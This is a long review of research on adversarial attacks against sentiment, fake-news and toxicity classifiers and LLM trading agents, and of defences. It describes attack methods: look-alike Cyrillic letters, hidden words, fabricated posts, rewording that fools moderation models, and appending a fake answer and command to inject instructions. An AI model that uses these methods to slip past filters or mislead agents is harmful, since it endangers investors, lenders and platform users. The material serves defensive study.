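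With more moderators, a platform could review posts further down the list. In a simulation, the reported number of moderators on Twitter prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. In the same simulation, preventing 80% of that exposure for English tweets would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The simulation used ordinary tweets, though. If many authors reworded their posts to lower the posts' scores, reviewers would have to read further down the list to find the same amount of hate.

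User reports give reviewers a way to find such posts that doesn't depend on a classifier's score. The posts that Jian and colleagues collected had all passed automatic moderation before users reported them. Reporting works best when readers recognise the harm and object to it. It works less well for a false story told in a neutral tone, which many readers may believe.

Reviewers also need to know whether the rule concerns tone or content, and they need practice applying it. In the meme study, the two experts agreed well with each other on both questions (kappas of 0.77 and 0.78), but each agreed much less with a trained non-expert (0.37 to 0.42). Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews of each post, targeted training and clear guidelines.

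## What manipulated sentiment does to trading and lending

A wrong sentiment label in trading or lending can cost somebody money. An automated trading program buys or sells without a person first reading the text, and a lender's model can turn the wording of an application into a higher or lower interest rate. On a social media platform, a moderator can read a flagged post before anyone acts on its label.

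### From a label to a trade

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading program that makes one decision per stock per day:

1. An LLM decides which company each headline is about.
2. FinBERT scores each headline from −1 to 1. The program averages the day's scores for each stock and then averages the last seven days, which gives s̄.
3. A neural network trained on past prices forecasts tomorrow's price. The program expresses the forecast as a fractional change from today's price, Δ.
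4. The program combines the two signals as Σ = w_p Δ + w_n s̄, where the two weights add up to 1.
5. If Σ is above a threshold τ, the program buys. If it is below −τ, the program sells short, meaning that it sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. In between, it holds cash.

The averaging gives some protection against a single wrong label. FinBERT's scores for nine headlines about the chipmaker NVIDIA on 1 August 2024 averaged 0.50. Changing one score from 0.90 to −0.92 would lower that day's average by 0.20 but the seven-day average by only 0.03. The trade changes only if Σ was already that close to a threshold.

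Suppose that a trader puts $10,000 on each signal, and a stock with good news rises 3% the next day.

| Label | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Buys | +$300 |
| Neutral | Holds cash | $0 |
| Negative | Sells short | −$300 |

If the stock rises, a flip from positive to neutral costs the trader $300 and a flip to negative costs $600. If it falls, both flips save money, so the two-to-one ratio is an average over many trades and applies only to a trader whose labels are right more often than not. Johnsen calls positive-to-negative flips "catastrophic" for this kind of strategy. He concludes that FinGPT, whose labels mostly flip to neutral, is safer to trade on than its flip rate suggests.

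A trader who never sells short holds cash after either flip, so both flips cost that trader the same. The trader's current position also matters. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested trading agents in which a language model reads prices and news and then decides to buy, sell or hold. A fabricated report of good earnings changed the agent's decision in 71% of trials, but one of bad earnings did so in only 22%. They attribute the gap to agents that owned no shares and had no plan to buy any, since such agents have little to change in response to bad news.

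### Simulated losses

In an early experiment, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*) attacked three models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Because outsiders can't edit other people's tweets, the attack added a quote tweet that repeated the original with one word changed. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in the phrase "expected to be filled in on Tuesday" switched the forecast for the mining company BHP from up to down. A human reader would probably take the new word for a mistake.

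The attack changed 12% to 20% of the forecasts the models had got right, compared with 5% to 12% for a random version of it. Xie and colleagues then simulated trading on one model's forecasts for about two years, starting with $10,000. The money shrank to about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. Their headline figure of 32% is the $3,200 difference as a share of the starting sum.

The strategy lost a quarter of the money even without the attack, so an investor would probably have stopped using it. The attack also needed access to the model's internals, and it targeted forecasts that turned out to be correct, which nobody can identify until the next day's price is known. If the trading simulation selected forecasts the same way, it overstates the loss from the attack.

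Rizvani and colleagues tested a trading program that, without manipulation, earned 19.2% over 14 months from February 2024 on a simulated $1 million spread over ten large US stocks, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only prices. They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, let the program trade normally for the rest of the period, and repeated this for each stock and day with news.

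Both kinds of change to the headlines were invisible to a human reader. One replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, and the program then failed to match 99% of the headlines to the right stock. The other added negative words that the web page hid from readers but the program still picked up.

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the 14-month return | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |
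| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

In the worst case, for Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, the look-alike letters wiped out almost the whole profit. In the best case for the victim, they raised the return by 4.6 points. When OpenAI's o3 replaced FinBERT, the letters moved the return up or down by only 0.5 points on average.

An average loss of more than 3 points is large for an attack on one day's headlines about one stock in ten. Rizvani and colleagues attribute it to a cascade in which one changed trade alters how much money is available for the next, so the two simulations drift apart. This cascade also makes the result noisy. Rerunning the simulation many times, with one day's decision changed at random each time, would show how much of the loss comes from the attack and how much from any disturbance.

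Wang and Saxena found a much smaller effect from a single fabricated post. They gave an agent $10,000, plus $10,000 of borrowed money, and ran it for two months on each of six stocks. One bullish post left the account $30 better off on average, and one bearish post left it $125 better off. Repeating the posts throughout the period had a larger effect, but not always a harmful one, because the attacker chose the direction of the trades but did not control stock prices. Bullish posts left the victim $1,309 richer on average, mostly because one stock soared, while bearish posts cost $309.

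### Seen, hidden and false

These experiments test different attacks, though they are often cited together. When someone rewords a sentence, a person and a classifier read the same text and disagree about it, whereas hidden words or look-alike letters change only what the classifier reads, so the person's view of the headline stays the same. Look-alike letters also barely move FinBERT's sentiment score, since they work by hiding which company the news is about. The 17.7-point loss therefore can't be used to estimate the losses that rewording could cause.

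Wang and Saxena's posts are visible but false, and their effect depended mostly on the event they claimed. Fabricated regulatory or legal news changed the agent's decision in 67% of trials. Posts that offered only a vague change of mood changed it in 26%, and 52% of those changes were in the intended direction, which is about chance. Changing the tone without making a factual claim seems to be a weak way to steer such an agent.

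Wording still mattered when the text contained a claim. One false report that had changed the decision every time had no effect once the researchers removed either its source or its signs of urgency. This is partly sensible, because an unsourced rumour deserves less weight, but a liar can invent a source as easily as a claim. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Five of the strongest attacks changed GPT-5's decision in 45% of tests.

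Liu and colleagues' attack falls somewhere between rewording and fabrication. It finds text that misleads the classifier, makes that text fluent, and appends it to the unchanged original. The attack requires access to the classifier's internals. Its highest success rate was 93.4%, for FinBERT on positive news tweets, and the lowest for any of the four classifiers was 84.5%. Although the paper's title refers to stock prediction, the classifiers label sentiment, and the paper reports errors in labels and predictions rather than money lost.

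The researchers also attacked agents built for financial analysis. The accuracy of one agent, which ran on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fell from 89.4% to 36.2%. The paper reports this 53.2-point drop as the attack's success rate. Most papers divide the drop by the original accuracy, which gives about 60%.

It's less certain that the longer texts kept their polarity. An LLM rated their naturalness 4.5 out of 5, and their embeddings had a similarity of 0.85 to those of the originals. But a text can score well on both measures and still reverse the original opinion, and an added sentence can easily do that.

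The best evidence on faithful rewording is still the flip rates that Leippold and Turetken measured. Johnsen points out that they did not weight these rates by economic cost. The investing newsletter klementoninvesting predicts that funds relying on such models will lose much of their profit, and possibly all of it. A rough calculation suggests a smaller loss unless the rewording is widespread. Suppose one in 20 of the texts a fund trades on has been reworded, half of those flip to the opposite label, and every text is worth the same to the fund. The fund then loses 0.05 × 0.5 × 2, or 5%, of what it earns from news. If the flips go to neutral instead, it loses 2.5%.

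### Loan descriptions

In peer-to-peer lending, people borrow from other people through a website, and applicants often describe in their own words why they need the money. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) studies transformer models that use these descriptions to predict who will fail to repay. Small changes to a description that preserved its meaning could substantially alter a model's output, distorting the estimated risk and leading to mispriced loans.

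The following figures are invented, but they show how the mispricing works. A lender needs to get back 4% more than it lends, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. If the probability of default is p, the one-year interest rate r has to satisfy

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.04

A borrower with an 8% risk of default should pay 13.0%, and one with a 5% risk should pay 9.5%. If the first borrower rewords the description and the model's estimate drops to 5%, the lender charges 9.5%, and its expected repayment is 0.92 × 1.095, or about 1.007 times the loan. On $10,000, that is roughly $330 less than it needs. A borrower whose true risk is 5%, but whose wording raises the model's estimate to 8%, pays about $360 too much in interest on the same amount.

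A lending model should estimate the applicant's credit risk, not the polarity of the text. A cheerful application and a gloomy one from the same person should get the same estimate if the person's circumstances are the same. Style may be informative while applicants write their own descriptions, because careful writers may also be careful with money. Once many applicants have an LLM write their descriptions, the style reflects the LLM more than the applicant.

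### Companies that write for machines

Companies, like borrowers, write text that models use to judge them, such as annual reports and results announcements. Their investor relations departments routinely choose the words carefully, which is legal as long as the text doesn't mislead. Posting false news to move a share price is market manipulation.

A company could write that demand "was below last year's level" instead of "was weak", avoiding a word that a sentiment word list may count as negative.

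*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether companies write their filings with machine readers in mind. The researchers couldn't directly observe how much of a filing's audience was machines, so they estimated it from how often programs downloaded a company's filings and how much of the company belonged to investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process. They also toned down language that algorithms would classify as negative.

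Companies with many machine readers might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked at 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published their finance word list, and 2018, when BERT became available. A company can't deliberately avoid the words on a list that doesn't exist yet. If measured negative sentiment falls after a new tool appears, that is therefore better evidence that companies were responding to machines than a simple correlation would be.

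The effect was stronger among companies that needed outside financing, which have more to gain from a favourable reading. It was also stronger among companies at low risk of being sued, which suggests that managers see softer wording as a legal risk. Shareholders who lose money may later argue that the company played down the bad news.

Cao and colleagues measured tone, so their result doesn't show how often softer filings misled investors. A softer filing that keeps its facts is a tone rewrite, so its label should stay negative for an investor who wants to know how the company is doing. But for a trader predicting the next day's price, the softer label may be correct for a while if many other traders use the same word list, because their buying raises the price.

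### Who gets to place the text

The strongest practical objection to the trading attacks concerns access. According to klementoninvesting, funds usually take their text from official news feeds or live Twitter data, so an attacker would have to break into the feed. Rizvani and colleagues also consider tampering inside a news vendor unlikely. In their survey of 27 people working in financial technology, 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news their models use. Even so, 24 of the 27 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade. (The researchers had invited 83 people, whom they found through their own searches, so the sample may lean towards those who already worried about this.)

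The objection is strong for hidden text but much weaker for social media posts, which anyone can write. It also applies more to large funds than to small investors. The broker Robinhood now lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and these agents may read whatever their owners point them to. Trusted accounts can also be hacked. In 2013 hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes.

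A company can reword its own announcements without breaking into a trusted news feed. The feed guarantees that a results announcement came from the company, but the company chose every word of it. Johnsen argues that a company could cheaply weaken or reverse the sentiment signal in its own communications by rewording them.

An issuer can test its wording on FinBERT but not on a fund's private model, and a journalist may rewrite the announcement before a trading program reads it. An issuer mostly wants to turn a negative label into a neutral or positive one, but a neutral label only keeps the fund from selling short. A fund that also compares the reported figures with forecasts will see the bad news anyway.

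Labels can also change by accident. The same newsletter presents this as the more practical lesson, since a journalist's ordinary choice of words may be enough to flip a label. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's search flipped about 11% of sentences using four paraphrases each, so a single paraphrase would change FinBERT's label for between about 3% and 11%. A company's deliberate flips all go in its own favour, while accidental flips go in both directions and partly cancel out across many stocks.

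LLMs add another round of rewording. klementoninvesting reports that Bloomberg's terminals now show an AI summary above news articles, apparently without anyone checking it first. A program that trades on the summary reacts to words that neither the company nor the journalist chose. The summary could undo a company's careful phrasing or soften bad news that the company had reported plainly.

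## Defences and how well they hold

Researchers usually test a defence by collecting rewrites that fooled a classifier, adding the defence and counting how many still fool it. The attacker in this kind of test doesn't know about the defence, whereas in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and attacks the defended system.

The two tests can give very different results. A spell-checker would turn "wlthout" back into "without", so it would score almost perfectly on a stored set of misspelled reviews. An attacker who knew about it would switch to correctly spelled synonyms. A stored set of rewrites can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it holds. Of the defences below, only the classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained were tested with attacks rerun against the defended version, and nobody redesigned those attacks to get around the training.

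### Neutralising the text first

Tahmasebi and colleagues built a system called AdSent to counter the drop in fake-news detection that their tone rewrites caused:

1. An LLM rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, using the same prompt as the attack.
2. The researchers train Llama-3.1-8B on the neutral versions to answer "fake" or "real".
3. When a new article arrives, the LLM neutralises it before the trained model classifies it.

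If the rewriting works, angry and cheerful versions of the same story become nearly identical before they reach the detector, so the tone can't affect the label.

The table compares AdSent with SheepDog on several versions of the 90 PolitiFact test articles (macro-F1, in per cent). The last four rows come from an attack that SheepDog's developers designed, in which an LLM imitates the style of a known publisher.

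| Test articles | AdSent | SheepDog |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.90 | 89.92 |
| Neutral tone | 87.76 | 82.98 |
| Real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* | 85.47 | 80.99 |
| Real articles in the style of *The Sun* | 84.38 | 79.89 |
| Fake articles in the style of CNN | 87.74 | 82.36 |
| Fake articles in the style of *The New York Times* | 86.64 | 81.24 |

AdSent beat SheepDog on each publisher style, although SheepDog had trained against those styles and AdSent had not. The lead was only four or five of the 90 articles per style. On the neutral versions, AdSent classified 79 articles correctly and SheepDog 75, and the two systems were level on the original articles. Every comparison uses the same 90 stories, so AdSent's repeated leads are weaker evidence than they would be on separate sets of stories.

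The main comparison also favours AdSent because it uses neutral articles, which only AdSent was trained on. Tahmasebi and colleagues give no AdSent scores for the positive and negative rewrites that motivated the system. On GossipCop, AdSent's macro-F1 is 78.33 in the paper's table and 78.56 in its text. Both figures are far above SheepDog's 39.63, but DeBERTa, a small model with no defence, reached 70.35.

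AdSent also uses a much larger model than SheepDog, an 8-billion-parameter Llama instead of a version of RoBERTa. Without a comparison to the same Llama model trained on the original articles, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from neutralising the articles and how much from the larger model.

In another test, both systems trained on PolitiFact and classified articles from a different collection that contains satire, hoaxes and propaganda. SheepDog scored 66.34 on the original articles and 59.67 on neutral versions. AdSent scored higher on both, and its score dropped less on the neutral versions.

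The neutraliser needs one LLM rewrite per article, and each rewrite risks changing a fact. An attacker who knows about it can run a similar one and keep only the versions of a false story that still get past the classifier after neutralising. Tahmasebi and colleagues didn't test this attack.

Neutralising makes sense for fake news because tone has no bearing on whether a story is true. It's much riskier when sentiment is the thing to be measured. Take "The script is horrible" and three neutral versions that an LLM might return:

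- "The film has a script." The opinion is gone, and so is the polarity.
- "The script could be improved." The opinion survives in a weaker form.
- "The reviewer considers the script very poor." Only the tone has changed.

A neutralised text is safe to classify only if it keeps the writer's opinion. An instruction to keep the facts doesn't guarantee this, since an opinion isn't clearly a fact. If a filter enforces a rule against rude language, neutralising would remove the rudeness it has to detect.

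A neutraliser suits company results better, because "Sales slumped 12% to just €44 million" is still bad news when rewritten as "Sales fell 12% to €44 million". But it may also turn "Operating profit rose to €566 million from €515 million" into "Operating profit was €566 million, compared with €515 million", and FinBERT often mislabels sentences that compare figures without a word such as "rose" or "fell". Anyone who put a neutraliser in front of FinBERT would probably also have to retrain FinBERT on neutralised sentences.

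### Training on rewritten examples

In adversarial training, the developer adds altered texts to the training data under their original labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore the alteration. This works only if the alteration keeps the polarity. If a rewriter turned a negative review into a positive one, the classifier would learn from a wrong label.

Xu and colleagues tested this on an LSTM (an older type of neural network) that classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They compared three ways of hardening it. Two added training examples from existing word-swap attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler. The third trained the classifier alongside their own generator, which kept producing new examples during training. They then attacked each hardened classifier with four methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

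| Classifier | No attack | HotFlip attack | TextFooler attack | Generator attack | TYC attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Trained on HotFlip | 96.6 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 83.2 | 69.5 |
| Trained on TextFooler | 96.9 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 86.3 | 73.1 |
| Trained with the generator | 97.2 | 97.1 | 76.5 | 90.0 | 76.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed after the training, but training on HotFlip examples made the classifier weaker against HotFlip. Xu and colleagues suspect that the examples were too poor to learn from, since HotFlip made swaps such as "ginko" for "hard". Training on TextFooler examples gained less than one point against TextFooler.

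The 97.1% against HotFlip seems to overstate the classifier's robustness. HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients to choose its swaps, and training can make gradients useless as a guide without removing the weakness. TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, brought the same classifier down to 76.5%.

Training SheepDog on publisher styles helped somewhat against changes of tone. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made real articles negative and fake ones positive, SheepDog lost only about half as many points as plain RoBERTa. However, it labelled nearly all neutral GossipCop articles fake. A plausible reason is that the training examples made the classifier less sensitive only to the changes they contained, which didn't include flat, emotionless versions of celebrity stories.

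Chen and colleagues found that classifiers trained to keep their label under synonym swaps also kept it more often when the meaning had reversed. A developer who trains on label-preserving rewrites should add counterfactual edits with the opposite label and test on both.

### Switching off parts of the classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the attention heads that let attacks on toxicity classifiers succeed. A transformer has many of these heads, each of which weighs the surrounding words in its own way, and the versions of BERT and RoBERTa they used have 144 each. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the classifier's error on comments whose classification an attack had flipped. If the error fell, the head had helped the attack. They then switched off the two worst heads permanently, which needs no retraining.

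They compared this with two kinds of adversarial training. One adds small worst-case changes to the embeddings during training, and the other adds attacked comments to the training data. The data were Wikipedia comments and GPT-3-written statements about minority groups. Each cell gives accuracy on attacked texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

| Classifier and data | No defence | Two heads off | Embedding changes | Attacked comments added |
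|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 0.0 (94.9) | 66.0 (94.7) | 42.7 (95.0) | 65.8 (88.7) |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 0.0 (94.5) | 73.1 (93.9) | 69.0 (94.9) | 59.1 (83.6) |
| BERT, GPT-3 statements | 0.2 (82.3) | 29.1 (81.4) | 35.0 (83.2) | 45.3 (82.9) |
| RoBERTa, GPT-3 statements | 0.0 (86.2) | 29.8 (85.5) | 38.7 (86.9) | 58.9 (86.5) |

The mix of comments in the Wikipedia test set explains much of why switching off two heads seems to stop so many attacks with so little loss of accuracy. Only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 comments, so at least 88% of its successes were harmless comments that the classifier now called toxic. A filter that never called anything toxic would be right on all of those and would also classify 92% of the unaltered comments correctly.

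Furniturewala and Zubiaga's follow-up test also supports this. With these heads switched off, RoBERTa lost 1.7 points of accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments when 10% of them were toxic, and 36.9 points when 90% were. They conclude that these heads detect toxic text. Switching them off makes the filter less likely to call anything toxic, so it wrongly flags fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones. A platform worried about hateful posts in polite wording needs a filter that is more likely to call text toxic.

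The RoBERTa results on GPT-3's statements are more trustworthy, because close to half of those attacked texts were toxic. In those tests, adding attacked examples to the training data raised accuracy to 59% without lowering accuracy on ordinary statements. With heads switched off instead, accuracy reached only 30%.

The figures for embedding changes on Wikipedia comments were taken at the best point in unstable training runs. After one more pass through the data, BERT's figure fell from 42.7% to 10.9% and RoBERTa's from 69.0% to 12.4%. The benefit of switching off attention heads varied with the group a statement was about, from about 10 points for Chinese people to more than 40 for Native Americans.

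In Llama Guard 2, an LLM-based safety filter, switching off one of the 1,024 attention heads recovered 37 points of accuracy on attacked statements. The heads that mattered for ordinary classification were in different layers, so switching that head off might reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga haven't measured this. They also didn't attack any model again after switching heads off. All their attacks swapped individual words and had full access to the model, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against LLM rewrites.

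### Catching or undoing the change

Sultana and colleagues ran three existing defences against the rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. None worked well.

The first defence was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. Its threshold was set to flag at most 1% of ordinary texts. It missed between 91% and 100% of the rewrites from the more elaborate attack, depending on the dataset. A filter that flagged 1% of texts at random would miss 99%. An LLM had written the rewrites, so another LLM did not rate them as improbable. Checking five-token stretches instead of the whole text did no better.

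An LLM asked to detect attacks missed at least 95% of the rewrites and flagged between 6% and 31% of unaltered texts. On hateful posts, GPT-4o flagged about 21% of the originals and 1% of the rewrites. This was not a fair test of LLM detection in general, because the prompt told the LLM to look for injected instructions, and the rewrites contained none. On texts that did contain such instructions, it made no mistakes.

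Paraphrasing the input before classifying it is meant to disrupt the wording that fooled the classifier. This undid 16% to 25% of the successful attacks on spam filters but only 1% to 10% of those on the other datasets. Paraphrasing hateful and toxic posts tended to soften them further, which helped the attacker.

These attacks weren't adaptive, but a defence that fails against them would do no better against an attacker who knew about the defence. Sultana and colleagues suggest building the defence into the rewriter instead, by training LLMs to recognise that rewording a spam message helps the spammer. That can't work for most sentiment flips, because "Make this results announcement sound more upbeat" is an ordinary office request, and a model that refused such requests would be of little use.

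Enhos and colleagues defend a BERT film-review classifier with the same dictionary of word swaps they use to attack it. Their defence assumes that every review has been attacked:

1. A spell-checker corrects the text.
2. The program looks for words that the dictionary lists as substitutes, such as "brainy", and puts back the likely original, "brilliant".
3. If several reversals are possible, it produces several versions, classifies each and takes a majority vote that includes the original text.
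4. If the vote is tied, it chooses the label opposite to the one BERT gave the original text.

The method did best of five defences against three of four older word-swap attacks, with F1 scores of 92 to 97, and second best against the fourth. It also had the highest accuracy on ordinary reviews, 91.9%. The F1 scores under attack are presumably higher than this because the stored attacks started from reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

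The defence reversed only 22% of the attackers' swaps. It restored the exact original word in 79% of those cases, or about 17% of all swaps. A rival defence, FGWS, restored about 29% on the same measure, so the first defence's good scores don't come from recovering the text. Reversing one influential word is often enough, and the rule for ties helps whenever the text has been attacked. On an untouched review, the same rule turns a tied vote into a mistake. The rule also has no clear meaning when there is a neutral label.

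Enhos and colleagues tested the defence on attacks generated in advance. The F1 of 99.4 against their own attack was nearly guaranteed, because that attack uses the same dictionary as the defence. They also published the dictionary, so an adaptive attacker can see which swaps to avoid. The most harmful swaps differ between BERT and older networks, so each classifier needs its own list. The defence can do little against a full LLM rewrite, because a dictionary of single words doesn't cover changes of syntax and emphasis.

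### Several models, standard forms and stronger models

A firm could run two classifiers and have a person review every text on which they disagree, so an attack would have to fool both. Johnsen reports that rewording changed 30% of FinBERT's labels and 22% of FinGPT's on the Financial PhraseBank. Both models would flip on about 7% of sentences if they failed independently, and on 22% if FinGPT failed only where FinBERT did. Leippold and Turetken chose paraphrases to suit each target model, so their flip rates don't show how often one paraphrase fools both.

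If an attack flips each of three models independently with probability p, a majority vote among them helps only when p is below 50%. The attack flips at least two of the models, and so the vote, with probability p²(3 − 2p). For p = 30% that is 22%, a modest gain. For p = 54%, FinBERT's flip rate on finance tweets, it is 56%, slightly worse than one model.

How often the same text fools different classifiers seems to depend on the type of attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests, TextFooler's word swaps cut an LSTM's accuracy to 62% but left BERT at 92% on the same reviews. Word swaps that Furniturewala and Zubiaga tuned on BERT and RoBERTa fooled Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time. Fluent rewrites transfer between classifiers much better. In Sultana and colleagues' experiments, those that fooled GPT-4o also fooled other classifiers in 68% to 100% of cases. Some of these were not mistakes, because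 the rewrite had made the hateful post milder and the new label was correct. Even so, a mixed group of models is probably a better defence against word swaps than against LLM rewrites.

For company results, a firm could ignore most of the wording by converting each sentence to a standard form. "From €515 million, operating profit reached €566 million" would become a record with three fields: operating profit, 515 before, 566 after. A short program would compare the two numbers, look up whether more of that item is good, and return "positive". Faithful rewordings of a sentence, such as "the loss narrowed" and "the loss fell", should produce the same record. If "profit" became "loss", the first field would change and so would the label, which FinBERT failed to change on 91% of the sentences that Cioboata and Bildea tested.

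The program that fills in the record then becomes the weak point. An attacker can omit the earlier figure, leaving nothing to compare, or describe the result only in words. The approach also doesn't extend to film reviews, which have no agreed fields. It should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it before anyone trades on its output.

Replacing a small classifier with a strong LLM helps against crude attacks. Leippold found in 2023 that context-aware models resisted rewrites that almost always beat word lists, and PromptAttack's typos and synonyms barely affect GPT-4o. But Sultana and colleagues still got many rewrites past GPT-4o by adjusting their attacks to each of its answers. The more elaborate attack cost about seven cents per text and the simpler one 1.5 cents. Rewrites also got past GPT-5.5, a newer model, in Jian and colleagues' moderation tests.

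Unlike FinBERT, a prompted LLM follows instructions, so an attacker can also try to fool it by ending a review with a fake answer and a new command. This fooled Llama-3-70B on 38% to 100% of texts, depending on the collection, but GPT-4o on fewer than 6%. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's text.

### Guarantees

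A guarantee would make adaptive testing unnecessary, because it would cover every attacker within a stated limit, including one who knows the defence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive one from the attackability index λ*, their measure of how far a small rewording can move the target's embedding. If γ is the margin and η is the largest distance the attacker may move the text in the reference model, no rewording can change the label as long as

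η√λ* ≤ γ

In the earlier two-dimensional example, λ* was 9 and the margin 0.5, so the certificate covers budgets up to 0.5/3, or about 0.17. This limit is exact for a classifier whose readout lies along the first axis. With a readout along the second axis, no flip is possible below 0.50, so the certified budget is only a third of the true limit. The gap is wider for FinBERT, where the certified budget is typically five to ten times smaller than the one the same theory gives when it uses FinBERT's actual readout.

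The certificate also rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier's response is proportional to the size of the change. For FinBERT this stopped being true well short of the nearest real paraphrase.
- The chosen directions of change include everything an attacker might do. A rewrite that restructures the whole text may fall outside them.
- The reference model measures meaning properly. A faithful paraphrase that the reference places too far from the original isn't covered, whatever a reader thinks of it.

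Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a version for the real, curved response, which subtracts a correction r(η) from the margin. The correction grows with the square of the budget and is larger where the reference barely responds to some direction of change. In their experiment, the search never found a flip at a distance that was safe for that sentence according to the simple version. This is reassuring, but the experiment covered only one classifier and one search.

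Extending the result from single sentences to a whole population gives an upper bound on the share of sentences that an attacker could flip. As the budget grew, the bound based on λ* for FinBERT almost immediately reached 100%, which rules nothing out. The version that uses FinBERT's own readout reached 100% at a budget of about 0.2, which is too small to reach even the nearest real paraphrase.

Without a useful certificate, developers tend to search for flips and report that they found none. If a search fails on every sentence in a random sample of 100, then with 95% confidence the same search would succeed on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, of all sentences. This bound applies only to that search, and a different rewriter or a longer list of candidates may succeed on far more sentences.

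A search that finds no successful attack would be a guarantee if its candidates covered the whole space of allowed rewordings densely enough. In a 32-dimensional space, as in one of the FinBERT experiments, a developer might want every point in the inner three quarters of the allowed region to have a candidate within a quarter of the budget. That would take at least 3³², or nearly two quadrillion, paraphrases per sentence, and it would certify only half the budget.

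Searching only along the direction that moves the score fastest takes far less computation. Five well-placed points on that line would recover 90% of the worst case, but nobody can generate a paraphrase at a chosen point in embedding space. The paraphrases that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari generated, up to 40 per sentence, typically left a gap along that line 83% as wide as the budget. The 61% of sentences that kept their label may have done so only because the search missed a paraphrase that would have flipped it.
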